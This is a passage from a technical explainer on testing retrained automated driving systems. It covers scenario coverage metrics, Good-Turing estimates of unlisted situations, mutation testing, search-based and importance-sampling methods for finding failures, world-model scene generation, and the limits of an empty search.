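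A coverage figure means little until the developer explains what it is a percentage of. ISO 21448 requires "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", as Reichenbächer and colleagues quote it, but that space has no agreed size. A more recent standard for test scenarios, ISO 34505, deals with coverage of requirements, of the operational design domain (ODD) and of test criteria, according to BSI, the British standards body. Each of these has a different total, so a suite could test every requirement and still leave out half the weather conditions in the ODD.

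Most coverage figures also stay the same when developers retrain the network, because they depend on the suite and the list rather than on the car. The figures can change if developers count what happened in the runs instead of what the tests were meant to contain. For example, if the retrained car stays in its lane in 30 lane-change tests, those runs no longer count as covering lane changes.

### Cells, combinations and classes

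One way to measure coverage is to divide parameter ranges into cells. Splitting each of the five ranges in the motorway lane change into ten bands gives 100,000 cells, so 2,000 tests, each in a different cell, cover 2% of them. With two bands per range there are only 32 cells, and the same tests could cover them all. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, point out that someone has to choose the parameters and limit their number, or 100% coverage becomes impractical. A cell counts as covered after a single test, even if the car would fail elsewhere in it.

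Some faults appear only when several conditions coincide, so testers also count how many combinations of values a suite covers, taking *t* factors at a time. Suppose there are four factors with three values each: weather (dry, rain, fog), light (day, dusk, night), road (straight, bend, slip road) and the vehicle ahead (car, truck, motorcycle). These give 81 complete combinations but only 54 pairs of values. Each test contains six pairs, so nine well-chosen tests cover all 54 pairs, but only 36 of the 108 combinations of three values. If a retrained network misses motorcycles only in fog at dusk, a nine-test suite with 100% coverage of pairs has about a one in three chance of including that combination.

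Other combinations are impossible, such as a lane change on a road with one lane. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, exclude these by arranging features in a tree, where lane changes appear only under roads with several lanes. Each permitted selection of features is a scenario class. In their introductory example, a car turns left at a junction while another car approaches and a pedestrian crosses. The car could also go straight on, and the oncoming car, the pedestrian or both could be absent, which makes eight classes. A recording of the original situation covers one of them, or 12.5%.

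They then ran 100 five-minute simulations of city traffic and analysed them from every vehicle's viewpoint. This gave 1,104 hours of driving, which they cut into 113,767 segments. Coverage depended on which features they included in the tree.

| Features in the tree | Classes seen at least once |
|---|---|
| Roads, signs and the car's own manoeuvres | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
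| Pedestrians crossing, in all environmental conditions | over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads and other road users together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The 26% is hard to interpret. 3,702 classes in the full tree went unseen, but the tree's rules give only an upper limit on the number of possible classes, so some of these may never occur on any road. Schallau and colleagues found it more useful to list the five pairs of features that never appeared together, which included a stop sign in heavy traffic and overtaking at a red light. A class also counts the same however often it appears. In the tree for roads and other road users, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for three quarters of all segments.

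Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. A neuron is a unit that computes one number from its inputs, and it counts as covered if at least one test raises that number above a threshold. If the tests activate 870 of a network's 1,000 neurons, coverage is 87%. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a test can't reveal a bug in a line of code it never runs.

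In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether the idea carries over by generating test images designed to raise neuron coverage. Tests with higher coverage detected fewer faults and used less natural images. Yang and colleagues reported in 2022 that generating tests for coverage was less effective than changing images in the direction that most increases the network's error, which confirmed another study from 2020. Yuan and colleagues had more success in 2023 with a measure based on how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. But Shin (2026) objects in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* that neuron coverage and its variants examine one component in isolation and so miss faults in how components work together. A neuron may also respond to different things after retraining, so coverage can stay at 87% even when the system behaves quite differently.

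### How motorway data reached 100%

De Gelder and colleagues measured coverage with tags, which are labels such as "truck" or "vehicle at side, left lane". They used HighD, a collection of drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the automated car and assumed it could see 100 metres. They extracted about 237,000 scenarios in ten categories. The most common category was following a vehicle at steady speed, with 102,308 scenarios, and the rarest was merging into an occupied lane, with 819.

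Their measure checks whether every tag occurs often enough in every category:

$$\text{tag coverage} = \frac{1}{k\,c\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{c}\min(n,\,N_{ij})$$

Here $k$ is the number of tags, $c$ the number of categories, and $N_{ij}$ the number of scenarios in category $j$ that carry tag $i$. The developer chooses $n$, the number of scenarios required for each pair of tag and category. Because the formula counts at most $n$ scenarios per pair, a surplus in one pair can't make up for a gap in another. The 18 tags and ten categories form 180 pairs. The rarest pair has 12 scenarios, so coverage is 100% for $n = 10$. For $n = 100$, nine pairs have too few scenarios, and coverage calculated from the published counts is 96.6%.

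All 18 tags describe the type, position or movement of nearby vehicles. If de Gelder and colleagues had added a tag for heavy rain and found no matching scenario, coverage would have fallen from 100% to 94.7% with the same data. In practice the tags should come from the ODD, so the figure can only be as good as the description of the ODD.

Three other measures show whether the categories account for everything in the recordings. Time-based coverage is the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario. With $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of moments and $M(t)$ for the number of scenarios under way at moment $t$, it is

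$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{time}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\min\bigl(1,\,M(t)\bigr)$$

This came to about 75%. In the other quarter of the moments, either no nearby vehicle did anything that fitted the ten categories or there was no other vehicle. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues warn that two very broad categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also give 100% but miss important details.

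Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant vehicles that play a main part in some scenario:

$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{actor}} = \frac{|\mathcal{A}\cap\mathcal{B}|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

$\mathcal{A}$ contains the vehicles that count as relevant and $\mathcal{B}$ those with a main part. The result was 100% only when "relevant" meant within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. At 15 metres it was already lower, because in a traffic jam this includes vehicles in front of the one the car is following. Vehicles two lanes away had no main part in any category. The remaining measure also takes account of time:

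$$\text{actor coverage over time} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\frac{s_a}{r_a}$$

There are $m$ relevant vehicles. Vehicle $a$ is relevant for a time $r_a$ and belongs to at least one scenario for $s_a$ of that time. A vehicle that is relevant for 20 seconds but belongs to a scenario for only five of them counts as 25% covered.

These figures help find gaps in a scenario collection. But they all refer to the data already collected, so a high figure doesn't show that the data include everything that happens on motorways. De Gelder and colleagues define completeness more narrowly, as data free from missing values, and leave measuring it to future work. They also leave open how to measure whether the ODD matches the conditions in which the car will operate.

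### What labelling errors do to coverage

The figures also depend on how accurately software recognises scenarios. False detections make coverage look higher, and missed ones make it look lower. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) give error rates for a method that takes little computing to label scenes from the automated vehicles of the American company Nuro. The labels are 68 types of conflict from a large study of everyday driving, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. The researchers used 8,000 labelled scenes to train a large model that reads images and text, and had it label 80,000 more. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, to predict those labels from features that the car's perception software already computes.

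SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. Its average precision was 82% and its recall was 79%, so about 18 of every 100 conflicts it reported were not in the reference labels, and it missed about 21 of every 100 conflicts in those labels. The large model agreed with the reference on 84.5% of individual labels. A mostly automated tool produced the reference labels, which Yildiz and colleagues treat as human labelling, so the true error rates may differ.

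False detections are especially harmful when one example is enough to count a type as covered. Suppose a kind of conflict never occurs in 90,000 scenes, but the software wrongly reports it in one scene in 10,000. The developer then sees nine reports and counts the type as covered. Checking a few examples of each rare type by hand helps guard against this.

Retraining the car's perception network also changes the features that SCOUT takes as input, so developers would probably have to retrain and recheck SCOUT before comparing coverage between versions.

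### Estimating what the list leaves out

A type of situation that nobody has listed can't lower any of these percentages, so developers need a sample of real driving to estimate how much is missing. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many random football stickers a collector must buy to get every player. Each type of situation is a player, and each recorded situation is a sticker.

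They assume that one undiscovered type exists, with probability $p$, and scale down the probabilities of the known types to make room for it. A computer then draws situations at random until every type has appeared, including the hypothetical one, and repeats this many times. The developer needs as many recorded situations as were enough in 95% or 99% of the repetitions. (An exact formula exists, as *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) shows, but it sums over every subset of types, and 45 types have about 35 trillion subsets.)

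If the hypothetical type is much rarer than the known ones, the number of situations needed is close to what the zero-failure formula gives, about $3/p$ for 95% confidence.

In one example, Hauer and colleagues have collected 50,000 situations of 45 known types. They need 46,561 situations to be 99% confident that no undiscovered type makes up one in 10,000 situations or more, so they have enough. If the threshold were one in 100,000, they would need 512,982 and would have to keep collecting.

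Three of the four sets of frequencies in the study, including this one, are fictional. The method assumes that situations are independent and that the sample represents the places where the car will drive. Hauer and colleagues caution that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal situations typical of mountains.

The result is also limited because it covers each undiscovered type separately, not all of them together. Suppose there are 1,000 rare types, each of which makes up one in 100,000 situations. None reaches one in 10,000, so the list can pass even with many of them missing. After 50,000 situations, about 607 would still be unseen, and together they would make up about 61 in every 10,000 situations.

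The Good-Turing estimate measures that total. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on work with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. With $f_1$ for the number of types seen exactly once in $n$ observations,

$$\text{probability that the next situation is of a new type} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

This is because an observation removed from the sample would be new to the rest only if its type appears nowhere else, which is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ observations. In the example above, about 303 of the rare types would have appeared exactly once, and 303 in 50,000 is again 61 in 10,000.

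If a developer records 100,000 situations and finds 12 types that occur only once, the estimated share of situations that belong to unrecorded types is 12 in 100,000. A car that meets 100 situations an hour would then meet a new type about every 83 hours. If the suite includes every recorded type, this is also the estimated share of situations outside the suite, and the bound on the total failure rate can't be lower than that. If the suite omits some recorded types, the developer has to add their share to the estimate.

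Software testers use the same formula. *STADS* (2018) treats each distinct program behaviour as a species and estimates the chance that the next random test will reveal a new one. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if no test has exposed an error so far, that chance is an upper bound on the probability that the next test will expose one, because an error would be a new behaviour. The bound applies only to further tests from the same generator, so developers would have to draw their tests from real traffic to apply it to driving on the road.

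### How far to trust the estimate

Chance alone could have produced 7 or 18 single sightings instead of 12. The uncertainty can be much larger if most types are rare. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about $0.61/n$ for $n$ observations. With 100,000 observations, that means a typical error of 25 in 10,000, about 20 times the estimate in the example. But a sample from such a population would normally contain far more than 12 single sightings, so this worst case is unlikely to apply here. No method works for every distribution. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that any estimator needs some assumption about how the rare types are distributed.

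For driving data, a more practical problem is that neighbouring observations depend on one another. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that this dependence can leave the Good-Turing estimate far too low, however much data one collects. Suppose a car follows a horse-drawn carriage for ten minutes and the software cuts the recording into 20 situations. The software then counts the carriage 20 times, although the car met it only once, so the carriage adds nothing to $f_1$. Counting separate encounters would avoid this error, but drives on the same road or in the same week may still resemble one another.

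More data also narrows the gaps slowly if there are very many rare types of scenario. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios could then cost more than a developer can afford.

The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides situations into types. If everything counts as "driving", there is one type and the chance of meeting a new one is zero. If exact speeds and distances define a type, every observation is unique, $f_1$ equals $n$, and the next situation is almost certain to be new. Both results are correct for the types chosen.

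In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort 9,841 scenarios from HighD into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then used the coupon-collector method to estimate how many scenarios were needed at 95% confidence, assuming a hypothetical type that makes up one in 1,000 situations. The method required 3,853 scenarios for 64 categories, 29,986 for 128 and 35,773 for 253. The sample was therefore large enough with 64 categories but too small with 128 or 253. They describe the figures as approximations because they ran far fewer simulations than the method requires.

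The jump comes partly from the method. With more categories, some known ones become much rarer than one in 1,000, and the simulation continues until those have appeared too. Finding the hypothetical type alone would still take about 3,000 scenarios. The researchers had also balanced the data so that keeping lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common, which they are not on a motorway. The results therefore show how the number of categories matters, but they don't estimate how complete the list is for real traffic.

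A type seen once may also be too little to learn from or test on. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore estimate the total probability of all types with fewer than $\tau$ examples:

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}$$

$P(x)$ is the probability of type $x$ and $N_n(x)$ is how often it occurs in $n$ observations. With $\tau = 1$, this is the total probability of unseen types. Merging types cannot raise the result, so a coarse list gives a lower bound on the gap for a finer one. Pal and colleagues used data from wearable motion sensors. Adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement turned 14 activities into 44 and then 78 types, and the share of probability in types with too few examples rose each time. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples. The classifier may handle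 many of those types alike, so it would not necessarily fail in 95% of cases.

For a car, a useful set of types would group situations that the system handles the same way. Retraining can change these groups. The old version may have treated every truck alike, so one type called "truck ahead" was enough. If the new version mistakes a backward-facing car on a transporter for oncoming traffic, that type has become too broad. The Good-Turing estimate wouldn't change, because the recordings already contain plenty of trucks.

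### Would the suite notice a planted fault?

Even if the list is complete and the suite covers all of it, the tests may be too easy or the pass criteria too lenient to reveal a fault. Mutation testing checks this by planting faults on purpose. In ordinary software, a tool might replace a plus sign with a minus sign and run the tests again. The altered program is a mutant, and the suite "kills" it if at least one test gives a different result. The score leaves out equivalent mutants, whose behaviour is the same as the original's:

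$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants planted} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

Suppose testers plant 200 faults, 20 of which have no effect. If the suite catches 153 of the other 180, it scores 85%, and the testers can see from the 27 missed faults where to add tests.

Shin proposes planting faults in the messages between a driving system's modules. In the motorway lane change, one fault could delete the third car from the list that the perception module sends to the planner, for one second just before the automated car moves out. If the test still passes, the third car may be too far back to matter, or the pass criterion may be too weak. To choose realistic faults, Shin starts from a hazard analysis that identifies commands that would be unsafe in particular circumstances, such as holding speed when the system has not detected a vehicle ahead.

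Safety mechanisms can keep a car safe despite a fault, so Shin distinguishes two results. A mutant is weakly killed if it changes the steering, braking or accelerator commands but the car stays safe, and strongly killed if the car breaks a safety rule that it followed in the original run. If a mutant doesn't change the commands in any test, Shin treats it as equivalent to the original and leaves it out of the score. This can inflate a poor suite's score. For example, if a mutant deletes motorcycles and no test contains one, the mutant isn't counted and the suite could still score 100%.

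The proposal, from June 2026, contains no experiments. Mutation testing relies on the assumption that tests which catch simple faults also catch complicated ones. Studies support this for ordinary software, but Shin lists it as an open question for automated driving. Simulators whose results vary between runs also make it harder to tell whether a mutant changed anything.

Faults from retraining probably appear under narrower conditions than these planted faults. Deleting every motorcycle from the messages affects bright daylight as much as dusk, so one daytime test can catch it. A retrained network may miss motorcycles only at dusk, against certain backgrounds, and still pass that test. The method also works by altering messages, so it doesn't apply directly to systems in which a single network turns camera images into steering commands.

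Existing tools for neural networks can plant faults in the weights or the training data instead. Shin considers these tools inadequate for a whole driving system because they test the network on its own. But a developer could remove pictures of motorcycles at dusk from the training data, retrain the network, put it back in the car's software and run the whole test suite. The resulting faults would come from retraining, as they would in a real update, though each attempt would require a training run and the developer would still have to choose what to remove.

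## How are dangerous situations found that nobody had listed?

Developers find unlisted dangerous situations by running programs that search a simulator for conditions in which the car fails, and by looking through recordings from the road for unexpected events. They need to search because an estimate that 12 in 100,000 situations are of unrecorded types doesn't describe those situations. After retraining, they have to repeat much of this work.

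### Searching with a score

A search program needs something to vary, a score to improve and a rule for stopping. Hauer and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that varied the five lane-change parameters, used the safety margin as its score and stopped after at most 400 runs. Such an algorithm works even if the margin jumps unpredictably from one set of values to the next, but it takes many runs.

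Bayesian optimisation usually needs fewer runs. After each run, the program fits a statistical model to all the results. The model predicts the margin at untested values and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program then chooses the next run from values where the predicted margin is small or the uncertainty is large. If the margin shrank as the third car started closer, the program might try starting it closer still, or at a distance far from any earlier test. It stops when the budget runs out or the model predicts little further gain. The predictions rely on similar situations giving similar results, which may not hold for learned systems.

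Fuzzing comes from software security, where testers feed a program randomly altered inputs until it crashes. A driving fuzzer starts with a set of seed scenarios, changes another vehicle's route or speed in one of them, and runs the result. If the altered scenario looks promising, the fuzzer adds it to the set, and it repeats the process until time runs out. Many fuzzers use a genetic algorithm to pick the seeds, so the two families overlap.

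The failures a search finds depend on which scenarios it treats as promising. Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023), in *BehAVExplor*, tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in four traffic settings. They ran each search for 12 hours and repeated it five times. Their fuzzer keeps a scenario if it brings the car closer to breaking a rule or makes the car behave differently from before. For left turns at a junction, random testing found an average of 34 failures of 4.8 distinct kinds. The full fuzzer found 78 failures of 8.0 kinds, while a version that ignored new behaviour found 88 failures but only 4.6 kinds. In all four settings, that version found more failures than random testing but fewer kinds. A developer who judges a search by the number of failures may therefore be counting the same fault more than once.

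The comparison also included SAMOTA, which, like Bayesian optimisation, predicts results from earlier runs. It spent almost half its time on these predictions instead of running simulations, and found fewer failures than random testing in three of the four settings. Cheng and colleagues had to adapt it from a different driving system and simulator, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Sorting failures into kinds doesn't show whether each kind comes from a fault that engineers can repair. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) examined this question in *SafePlanner*. They read the code of Apollo's planner, which divides driving into 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign, and listed 80 possible changes from one scene to another. They combined 30 of these changes with different behaviours of one other vehicle to create 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm then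 varied that vehicle's position, movement and speed. It scored each run on the distance between the vehicles, the Apollo-driven car's drift from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. A run failed if the car collided, got stuck or didn't complete its task.

SafePlanner ran 20,635 tests and found 520 failures, which the researchers traced by hand to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. They repaired four causes, which accounted for 186 of the failures, and those failures disappeared without apparent side effects. The diagnosis of the rest depends on the researchers' reading of the logs. At most 113 of the failures were collisions. In most of the others, the car got stuck or failed to stop, pull over or reach its destination. In a nine-hour comparison, random testing found four distinct faults and SafePlanner found ten.

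One of the repaired faults left the car waiting indefinitely at a stop sign. Apollo holds the car there with a virtual wall, which the planner can remove only while it is in the stop-sign scene. If the car recalculated its route just after its nose had crossed the stop line, the planner switched to ordinary lane following and the wall stayed in place. A tester probably would not have listed that combination in advance. Kim and colleagues' search found it with the help of the planner's readable code, and they could repair it by editing that code. A neural-network planner has no such code to guide the search or to edit.

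Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested two driving systems built around neural networks, InterFuser and Transfuser, in the open-source simulator CARLA. Their program, Foresee, takes a drive that ended without a failure and looks for near misses, such as another vehicle crossing the car's path shortly before or after it. It cuts out ten seconds around each of the four riskiest moments and reruns each clip four times with changes, such as swapping the nearest vehicle for another model or altering that vehicle's steering. The table gives the average number of collisions over three repetitions, which started from 103 drives for InterFuser and 111 for Transfuser.

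| How the program chose its clips | Collisions, InterFuser | Collisions, Transfuser |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33 | 21 |
| Unusual camera images (SelfOracle) | 65 | 23 |
| Near misses (Foresee) | 94 | 28 |
| Around every second of the drive | 233 | not run |

The exhaustive search in the last row took 66.5 hours, compared with 6.4 for Foresee. Foresee found about four times as many collisions per hour, but only 40% as many in total. Naziri and Stocco count collisions rather than faults, so the share that came from real faults is unknown. About 70 of the 94 InterFuser collisions were side impacts, and the program could steer the nearest vehicle as sharply as the simulator allowed, so some of those crashes may have been impossible for any driver to avoid.

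### The most likely path to a failure

Almost any car will crash in simulation if an oncoming vehicle swerves into its lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the *most probable* sequence of events that ends in a failure. At each time step the program chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's change of speed or an error in a sensor reading. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, score a complete run as

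$$\sum_t \log p(x_t) + \begin{cases} R & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(x_t)$ is how likely the disturbance at step $t$ is in ordinary traffic, $R$ is a bonus for reaching a failure, and $d$ is how far the run was from a failure. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. In an example with invented numbers, a pedestrian speeds up slightly three times in a row, with a chance of one in ten each time, so the path has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A sudden leap into the road might have a probability of one in a million. If both end in a crash, the leap scores lower because it is less likely. The program learns from run to run which disturbances raise the score, and stops after a fixed number of runs.

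Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The car ignored anyone who wasn't yet in the road, and the program found collisions that resulted from this. The researchers already knew about the weakness, so the experiment tested the method rather than revealing a new danger. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that, in practice, the method tends to return failures that no car could avoid and to find the same types repeatedly. They found a more varied set of failures by building knowledge about driving into the score.

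The variant most relevant to an update runs the old and new systems side by side and rewards the search for finding failures of the new one that the old one avoids. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending collision, with its predecessor, TCAS. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search started from 2,700 situations and returned 27,000 paths, 28 of which ended in a failure of ACAS X. With the roles reversed, it found 39 failures of TCAS.

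ACAS X was clearly safer than its predecessor, with a 17% to 54% lower risk of such near collisions in large random simulations. But it still failed in some encounters that its predecessor handled safely. ACAS X alerts pilots later to reduce unnecessary alarms, and this sometimes left too little time when an aircraft was climbing or descending fast. The search found these negative flips without being given the encounters in advance, whereas a stored suite can reveal them only if it already contains the right encounters.

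### From finding failures to estimating their rate

In another experiment, the same method found a near collision from 18 of 100 starting situations. When other researchers simulated nearly six million random encounters with a later ACAS X prototype, about 1.7 in 10,000 ended in a near collision. The first rate is about a thousand times higher because the method searched for near collisions. For the same reason, the 520 failures that SafePlanner found in 20,635 tests don't mean that Apollo fails in 2.5% of real situations.

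Importance sampling produces many failures *and* a rate. Testers make dangerous conditions more common than they are in reality, then correct for this by giving each run a weight. As *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) sets out, the weight is the situation's real probability divided by its probability in the test. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the automated car then crashes 1% of the time. If testers make half of all runs hard-braking ones, each of those runs gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002:

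$$\begin{aligned}
\text{real frequencies:}\quad & 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 0.01 = 1 \text{ crash}, && \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-6} \\
\text{half hard braking:}\quad & 10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 50 \text{ crashes}, && \frac{50 \times 0.0002}{10{,}000} = 10^{-6}
\end{aligned}$$

The second approach takes a hundredth of the runs and gives a steadier estimate, because it rests on 50 crashes instead of one.

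This method works only if the testers know where the danger is. In the example, the other 5,000 runs contain no hard braking. If the car completes all of them without a crash, the zero-failure formula still allows a crash rate of up to 6 in 10,000 in ordinary encounters, which is 600 times the total the testers calculated. They may have good reason to rule that out for the old version, but a retrained network that sometimes misses a motorcycle in gentle traffic could crash that often, and the 50 hard-braking crashes would give no warning of it. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* therefore describes sampling schemes that cover each separate region of danger, but testers first have to find those regions.

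Realistic traffic makes this harder because there are many vehicles, and each can do something dangerous at any moment. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) addresses this by training the simulated traffic around the car. The other vehicles mostly drive as people do in recorded data, but at critical moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre more often than a person would, and the weights correct for the difference. The program learns nothing about crashes from uneventful moments, which make up most of traffic, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then drove a real car on two test tracks while its software responded to the simulated traffic.

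The method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Matching the precision of 100 million miles of ordinary simulated traffic would therefore take 1,000 to 100,000 miles. The result holds for traffic that matches the recorded data, so an error in the model of human driving causes an error in the estimated rate.

Developers design the dangerous traffic using stand-in models of the car, and they lose much of the speed-up if the real car behaves differently. To reduce this loss, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines several stand-ins and adjusts the mixture during the test. A developer who reuses traffic designed around the old version could face the same loss after retraining.

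### Scenes that a model invents

All of these methods can find only situations that the simulator can represent. Developers have started to widen that range with world models, which are neural networks trained on video to generate what a car's sensors would record next. An engineer supplies a description, a road layout or a real recording, and the model generates the scene step by step as the car drives through it, stopping after a set time. The model doesn't score how dangerous a scene is, so an engineer has to choose what to generate or add one of the search methods above.

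Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's model produces camera images and lidar data, which are distances measured with laser light. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's own sensors would have recorded. If someone films a car riding backwards on a transporter, engineers could test the software on that scene even if no Waymo car has encountered one.

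Older simulators that reconstruct recorded scenes are less flexible. NVIDIA, presenting its own world model, OmniDreams, writes that such simulators are limited by what the cameras captured and struggle with new or fast-changing scenes. The British company Wayve released the model GAIA-3 in December 2025. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says that its simulated results closely match real driving and that it now rejects only a fifth as many synthetic tests as before.

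Other recent work generates traffic movements rather than sensor data. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the self-driving truck company Waabi, note that searches for crashes often produce unrealistic behaviour. In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, they instead train a model to turn ordinary scenes into dangerous ones that resemble real and simulated examples. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) changes the scene at the start of a run but not the model of how other drivers behave.

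Waymo does not say how many faults its world model has exposed. Generating a scene with an elephant does not show how often cars meet one, so we cannot estimate the failure rate in use from a failure in that scene. The world model may also get the elephant's movements or lidar reflections wrong.

### What the road supplies

Recordings of real driving are realistic, but a fleet produces far more of them than people can watch. Engineers so write triggers, which are conditions that make a car save a clip and send it in. Examples are hard braking, a disagreement between two sensors, or an object that flickers in and out of detection. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, said in a 2021 talk that the company had written 221 triggers.

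A disengagement, when a human driver takes over or the system hands back control, also marks a clip worth examining. The signal is rough because nervous drivers take over when nothing is wrong and trusting drivers let mistakes pass. Waymo simulates what would have happened without the intervention, which helps identify unnecessary takeovers. A fleet without drivers no longer produces such takeovers.

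Surprise measures don't need a human reaction. If the car's software gave probability $p$ to what another road user then did, the surprise is

$$-\log_2 p$$

An event scores 1 if the software gave it a 50% chance of happening, and 10 if the software gave it a chance of about one in 1,000. SelfOracle, the second method in the table above, applies this idea to images. It trains a network to compress and rebuild pictures of ordinary driving, and flags pictures that the network rebuilds badly.

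Both measures can miss a confident mistake. If the car mistakes the vehicle on the transporter for oncoming traffic and predicts that it will stay in its own lane, what happens next may not score as surprising. Retraining also changes the probabilities, so engineers have to run old recordings through the new network to find out which situations now score as surprising.

After finding an event, testers still have to turn it into a test. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) describes a pipeline that automates this step. The pipeline grouped records of real failures into 20 clusters and built a scenario for each, and 17 of the 20 scenarios fully matched their descriptions. But the clusters captured only 11 of the 14 types of scenario in the records, so three types that had already occurred never became tests.

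How much all this improves safety depends on how many kinds of hazard there are. Koopman made this point in a 2018 paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. A distribution has a heavy tail when rare kinds of event together make up a large share of all events. Suppose two cars each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles on average. The first meets 100 kinds of surprise, each once per 100 million miles. The second meets 100,000 kinds, each once per 100 billion miles. Engineers test both cars for a billion miles and fix everything they find.

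| | Car with 100 kinds | Car with 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises during testing | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Different kinds found | almost certainly all 100 | about 995 |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | no known kinds left | 1.01 million |

The engineers do the same amount of work on both cars, but the second is only about 1% safer afterwards. New hazards keep appearing at nearly the same rate as before, although each is so rare that the fleet will probably never encounter it again.

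Retraining might prevent more surprises than the table shows, because a network trained on one odd truckload may also handle others. If each fix eliminated ten kinds of surprise, the second car would go 1.11 million miles between surprises. Each fix would have to eliminate about 50 kinds to halve the rate of surprises. The calculation also assumes that no fix creates a new hazard, which is hard to guarantee when the fix is a retrained network.

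### What an empty search proves

If a developer searches the retrained version for a week and finds nothing, that result covers only the situations the search could produce. Kim and colleagues left out 50 of Apollo's 80 scene changes, including those that involve yield signs and valet parking, because the simulator's map lacked the necessary information or because testing them meant changing Apollo's settings. Their program could not have found a fault in how the car handles a yield sign, however long it ran. The tests also never reached the stage of Apollo's right turn at traffic lights in which the car creeps forward, because the car's configured speed always made it skip that stage.

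A test can miss a failure because it lacks a rule, just as it can because it lacks an object. Four of the 16 kinds of failure that Cheng and colleagues found involved driving over a line that the car may not cross. SafePlanner had no rule against this, so it could have simulated the same manoeuvres and recorded a pass, unless the car also crashed, got stuck or missed its destination. World models add objects, but somebody still has to decide what the car should do when it meets them. For example, a car that drives over a fire hose without hitting anybody passes if the pass criterion doesn't cover fire hoses.

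Developers can extend the simulator and the rules whenever they learn of a gap, but they cannot show that no gaps remain. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on finding such scenarios and wrote that they knew of no method for completely defining an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work.

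A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists, even among the situations the simulator can represent. When Lee and colleagues found no near collision from the other 82 starting situations, they couldn't tell whether none was possible or the program had missed one. Formal verification can prove that no failure exists, but only in a mathematical model of the system, and it becomes impractical for large systems. The zero-failure formula doesn't help either, because a guided search chooses each run based on earlier ones instead of drawing runs independently from real traffic.

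The value of an empty search depends on how often it would have found a fault that was there. If engineers think there is an even chance that the new version has a particular kind of fault, and the search finds such faults with probability $q$, then after an empty search the chance is

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

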